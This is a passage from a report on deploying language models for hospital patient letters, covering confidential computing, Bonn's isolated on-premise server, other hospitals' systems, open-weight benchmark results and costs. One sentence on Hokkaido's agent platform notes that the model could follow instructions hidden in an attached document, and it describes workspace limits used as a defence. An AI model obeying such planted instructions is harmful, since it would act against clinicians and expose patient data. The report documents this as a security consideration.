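The DSK recommends confidential computing as additional protection against other customers on the same machine and individual dishonest employees, but tells organisations to assume the cloud operator can still access the data. IMY also treats it as a complement to other safeguards. IMY examined truck video, and the DSK and Attoresi wrote about the technology in general, so none of them has approved it for sending patients' letters to a language model.

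Gematik, Germany's national agency for digital health, requires the companies that run the country's electronic patient record to process readable data in a "trustworthy execution environment", with technical measures that keep the operator's staff from accessing it. Operators also need gematik's approval and independent security reviews, so the agency does not treat isolation as sufficient on its own. A hospital can cite this as evidence that the technology is mature enough for health records, though a language model service changes far more often than a record system.

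Gematik's rule is also relevant to what counts as the state of the art under Article 32. Attoresi expects isolated memory to become as common as disk encryption. Because isolated memory can slow processing by as little as 1–3%, a host will find it harder to argue that it costs too much, and a hospital that chooses a service without it should record why. A hospital that does use it should record, as the DSK advises, which attackers it expects the isolation to stop, such as a technician with a login, and which it does not, such as the host acting under a court order.

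## Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital that doesn't want to depend on a host's contract, logs or isolated memory can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The heart-failure patient's letter then goes from the record system to a server in the hospital's data centre, and the summary comes back over the same internal network.

### What changes when there is no host

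When the hospital runs the model itself, the rules on processors, BAAs, transfers and certified hosting no longer apply to the model, and no outside company keeps a log of the letters.

These advantages last only while the hospital does the work itself. If it pays a software company to repair the server and the company's technicians can see letters, the rules on processors apply again. If those technicians log in from outside the EEA, the rules on transfers apply again too.

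The hospital still has its other duties, such as informing patients and limiting who can open which chart. Prompt logs also remain, and local logs are worse than a host's in one respect, because a hospital technician who reads them may be the patient's neighbour or colleague, while a host's reviewer has probably never heard of her.

The hospital also has to secure software written largely by strangers. A local system consists of the model's parameters, a program that runs them, a chat interface and many smaller packages, most of them free downloads. Malicious code in any of these could try to send letters out of the hospital.

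### The server in Bonn

Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) warn in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that running a model on local hardware does not by itself make patient data secure. They describe how University Hospital Bonn in Germany designed its system assuming that an attacker would get in somewhere.

One server has eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. In its first test, the server ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The European action against DeepSeek's hosted app does not affect this model. At one byte per parameter, the model would need 671 GB, more than the server's 640 GB, so the team used quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory.

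The software runs in containers, which are separate packages that each hold one program, and the team divided these among three network zones.

1. A doctor's browser connects to an entry program in the first zone, which accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network.
2. The entry program passes the request to the second zone, which holds the chat interface and the model. This zone has no route to any outside network.
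3. An optional third zone holds the few outward connections that the system needs, such as the one to the hospital's staff directory for checking logins. Each can reach only a fixed internal address.

A firewall on the server blocks all other outgoing traffic. Any malicious code hidden in the parameter files might run, but it could not send letters out.

Automated tests check that these barriers work. They try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall rules with the intended ones, and confirm that the entry program rejects unauthorised connections. If a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible while the system is running, the software shuts the containers down. Doctors then lose the tool until someone fixes the fault, but this is safer than leaving it running.

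The monitoring software found no breach of the network boundaries during the first week of use. Rare attacks may not occur in a single week, so the deliberate tests are better evidence. Neither the monitoring nor the tests protect against an intruder who logs in with a doctor's stolen password and reads that doctor's saved chats.

### What Bonn's own offices required

The hospital wanted to process reports with the patients' names still in them. Five bodies had to agree.

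| Body | What it required or provided |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and the formal decision to run the system |
| Data protection officer | A written assessment of the system, its data flows and its safeguards; chats kept for at most 30 days |
| Information security officer | A live audit and a separate document on the software, access controls and security measures |
| Works council, which represents employees | No usage statistics for monitoring staff; voluntary use |
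| Compliance department | A training course on AI before anyone gets access; human oversight; clear information that AI produced the text |

The software enforces the training rule. Completing the course adds an employee to a group in the staff directory, and the chat interface admits only members of that group.

Bonn's server can keep readable prompts for up to 30 days, the same as OpenAI's default for its abuse logs, but only the hospital controls the copies on Bonn's server.

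To detect a stolen login, which the Loire hospital failed to do for days, a hospital needs some record of who uses the system and when. The works council's condition at Bonn rules out statistics for monitoring employees. It probably still allows security alerts, but a hospital that copies the condition should write down which uses of the records it permits.

All five bodies belong to the hospital. They found the safeguards sufficient, but their approval doesn't bind a data protection authority, which could disagree after a complaint or a breach.

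### One week with 22 radiologists

In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system for a week in their normal work. They could choose from ten prepared prompts and afterwards rated each one they had used.

The median wait for the first token was 3.13 seconds, and the model then produced about 25 tokens a second. A five-sentence summary of about 150 tokens therefore takes roughly nine seconds, or longer with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants gave speed a median rating of 7 out of 10 and stability a median of 10.

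Translation had the highest quality rating, 9.5 out of 10, but only two people had used it. Correcting grammar and style scored 8.5, and none of its 13 users reported a critical error, meaning a mistake that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. Writing a report's conclusion from the findings had the lowest rating, 6.0, and three of its 16 users reported at least one critical error. Two of the 18 users who asked for corrections to a report's content also reported at least one.

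Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model works best when it rewords an existing text and worst when it has to add something new. The summary for the family doctor falls in between, because the model uses only the letter but selects what to leave out. The closest task in the pilot was simplifying reports for patients, and none of its seven users reported a critical error. But with only seven users, there would be about a 6% chance that none saw an error even if one user in three normally would.

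The radiologists also judged the errors themselves, so the count omits any they overlooked. The server never handled more than two requests at once during the test, which is little evidence of how well it performs now as an official service for more than 10,000 employees. Bonn has published the software, so other hospitals can at least repeat the security tests.

### Other hospitals

Four more university hospitals have described local systems since late 2025.

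| Hospital | Model | Hardware | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc, Brussels | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Eight H200 GPUs | 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations, May to October 2025 |
| Hokkaido University Hospital, Japan | Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion | Eight H200 GPUs | On the hospital network since September 2026 |
| University Medicine Magdeburg, Germany | Llama 3.2, 90 billion | One H100 GPU | 322 registered users among 5,511 staff |
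| Severance Hospital, Seoul | A model built on Llama 3, 8 billion | Servers inside the hospital | Drafts of emergency discharge summaries since November 2024 |

The Brussels system is the most closely tied to patients' records. A doctor opens the assistant from a patient's chart, and the record system issues a digital pass that covers only what that doctor may see (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). The Loire hospital lacked this restriction. In Brussels, summarising accounted for 26.5% of conversations. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers, so the hospital cannot rely on complaints to find errors. Of the 190 ratings, 100 were negative.

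Saint-Luc also notified the Belgian medicines agency that it had built a medical device for its own use. A hospital that assembles its own clinical tool can take on duties that a commercial supplier would otherwise have, and it is easy to forget to budget for them. Bonn, which defined its tool as text support that makes no autonomous clinical decisions, concluded that it was only a deployer under the AI Act.

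*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model on Hokkaido's server searches hospital documents, runs calculations and returns finished files. One user receives about 120 tokens a second, nearly five times Bonn's speed. The model could follow instructions hidden in an attached document. The team limits the damage by restricting the model to that user's own workspace and any shared folders the user has permission to edit. Doctors still have to export data from the record system by hand, and the team has not yet studied how the platform affects clinical work.

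The hospital in Magdeburg runs its language model on a single GPU. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44% of 91 respondents said they saved at least half an hour a week. Several complained that the model invented references. The respondents were registered users who volunteered, so the reported time savings are probably on the high side.

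The task in Seoul is the closest to the discharge letter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, trained a small model on 300 examples of each type of document. Two physicians gave 100 of its emergency discharge summaries an average safety score of 4.73 out of 5. Its pre-anaesthesia assessments, which draw on more varied records, scored 3.88, and the physicians judged that 16.5% of them would lead to worse decisions. The whole project, including staff, cost less than $1.5 million.

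A model can also run on the doctor's device. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs three small models on a phone to support psychiatric diagnosis. After compression, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 to 2 GB of memory. No data reaches a server, so the main risk is a lost or stolen phone.

### How far open-weight models trail

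Whether a local model is good enough depends heavily on its size. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) gave ten models invented patient charts that physicians could barely tell from real ones. It scored the models from 0 to 1, rewarding both finding the right items and leaving out wrong ones. *NIBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the analysis of brain scans, first with a written protocol and then without one.

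| Test | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Hospital*, listing a patient's diagnoses | 0.732 | 0.703 |
| *Synthetic Hospital*, summarising a chart | 0.532 | 0.550 |
| Japanese medical licensing examination, as Enda and colleagues report | 481 of 500 | 493 of 500 |
| *NIBench*, with a protocol | 0.845 | 0.994 |
| *NIBench*, without a protocol | 0.658 | 0.949 |

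The near-tie on patient charts needs some caution, partly because the winning open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, had helped write the invented charts, which may have favoured it. Seven physicians averaged only 0.05 on the summaries, so the score seems to reward long lists of findings more than the short summary a family doctor wants. Developers have released stronger hosted models since that test, and in *NIBench* every hosted model beat every local one.

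In *NIBench*, removing the protocol lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points for open-weight models and 0.09 for hosted ones. This suggests that a hospital running a local model needs to give it precise instructions, which are easy to write for a discharge summary with a fixed format but much harder for open-ended questions about a chart.

In other clinical tests, open-weight models did better than hosted models on some measures and worse on others. In dentistry, the best open-weight model in *GlobalDentBench* (2026) scored 56.4%, against 61.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper hosted models. On cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that a group of cautious open-weight models had "hard failures" in 4.2–7.7% of cases, compared with about 21% for the boldest hosted models, but the open-weight models were less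 decisive.

The main drawback of running a model inside the hospital is that many hospitals can run only small models, which can perform poorly. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.287 on listing diagnoses, less than half the best score. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports that Lausanne University Hospital tested only models of 1 to 24 billion parameters because of its limited computing capacity. A British study, *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, considered even one consumer GPU "unlikely to be available to most UK hospitals".

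Training a small model on a narrow task can close the gap with hosted models. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model trained to extract facts from radiology reports matched a leading hosted model and fitted on one 24 GB consumer GPU. The same approach is used for discharge summaries in Seoul. A hospital with modest hardware does better to train a small model for one kind of letter than to offer it to staff as a general assistant.

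### What it costs

Clinicians in a Mayo Clinic pilot reported a median of 1.5 to 2 prompts per workday (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*). A hospital with 1,000 clinicians and 20,000 discharges a year would make 460,000 requests a year if each clinician sent two prompts on each of 220 workdays and the model wrote one summary per discharge. Saint-Luc's software adds up to 50,000 characters of notes to a prompt, so each request might contain 15,000 tokens and produce 500.

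*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the hospital's 6.9 billion input tokens would cost $20,700 and its 230 million output tokens would cost $3,450.

For the local options, the table uses the $400,000 that Saint-Luc paid for its server and the $50,000 that Griot and colleagues give as the upper limit for a smaller one. The other assumptions are constant power use of 2 kilowatts for the Saint-Luc server and 1 kilowatt for the smaller one, electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and half the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year.

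| Cost per year | Hosted model | Large local server | Small local server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | $24,150 | None | None |
| Hardware, spread over five years | None | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Electricity | None | $2,600 | $1,300 |
| Engineer | None | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $24,150 | $142,600 | $71,300 |

The hospital would need about six times as many requests before the large server paid for itself. Heavier requests would narrow the difference. At 60,000 input tokens per request, the average for successful sessions in *Synthetic Hospital* in which models searched the charts themselves, the fees would reach about $86,000. But the estimate of use is generous, since Saint-Luc's 1,028 users sent 20,225 messages in 159 days, or about 46,000 a year. Newer hardware can also cost more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts an eight-GPU server of the latest generation at $1.013 million over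 five years, including power, cooling and maintenance.

Published claims that local servers save money usually assume heavy use. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a $150,000 server with $900,000 a year in fees for a "mid-sized hospital" that sends 648,000 requests a day, about 5,000 times Saint-Luc's actual traffic. Pan and colleagues find that small models can pay for themselves within three months, but they compare a server running at full capacity during working hours with the fees for the same output, and leave out staff and maintenance.

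At ordinary levels of use, a hospital that runs its own model pays extra for control over the data. The cost is easier to justify if the server is also used for other work, as it is at Saint-Luc for medical coding, model training and research.

### Whether a hospital can protect its own server

A hospital may secure a server less well than a large host would. Hosts employ security specialists around the clock, while the Loire hospital did not even require login codes from outside doctors. A server with no route to the internet also cannot fetch its own security updates, so someone has to bring them in. If a hospital's only model server fails, the ward loses its summaries, whereas a large host can usually move the work to another machine.

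However, the hospital has to defend its record system and staff logins whichever model it uses. Someone who steals a doctor's password can open the charts directly, however secure the host is. The fair comparison is therefore between the risk added by one well-isolated server on the hospital's network and the risk added by an outside company that receives every letter. A large host is also a more attractive target, since a single break-in could expose many customers. Bonn's published software makes isolation easier to copy, but a hospital still needs someone who understands what a failed test means.

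Hospitals without such staff may do better with a shared regional service. If ten hospitals of the size above together bought two large servers, one as a backup, and employed three engineers, they would spend about $525,000 a year, or $52,500 each, compared with $142,600 for a hospital with its own large server. Their 4.6 million requests would average about 0.6 a second over ten-hour workdays, below the roughly two a second that Saint-Luc's server can sustain.

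When hospitals share a model, some of the rules that local operation avoids apply again. The organisation that runs the service is normally a processor for each hospital and needs a contract with each. In France it would need a certificate for hosting health data, and in Germany, if it offered the model as a cloud service, a C5 attestation. The letters can still stay in the country, and a publicly owned operator has no commercial product to improve with them. However, one breach or failure affects all ten hospitals.

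Griot and colleagues name deployment at several sites as their next step, so the shared model is still largely a proposal among these projects. Until such a service exists, a small hospital with no one assigned to install security updates is probably better off using a well-chosen host with zero data retention than running a poorly maintained server of its own.
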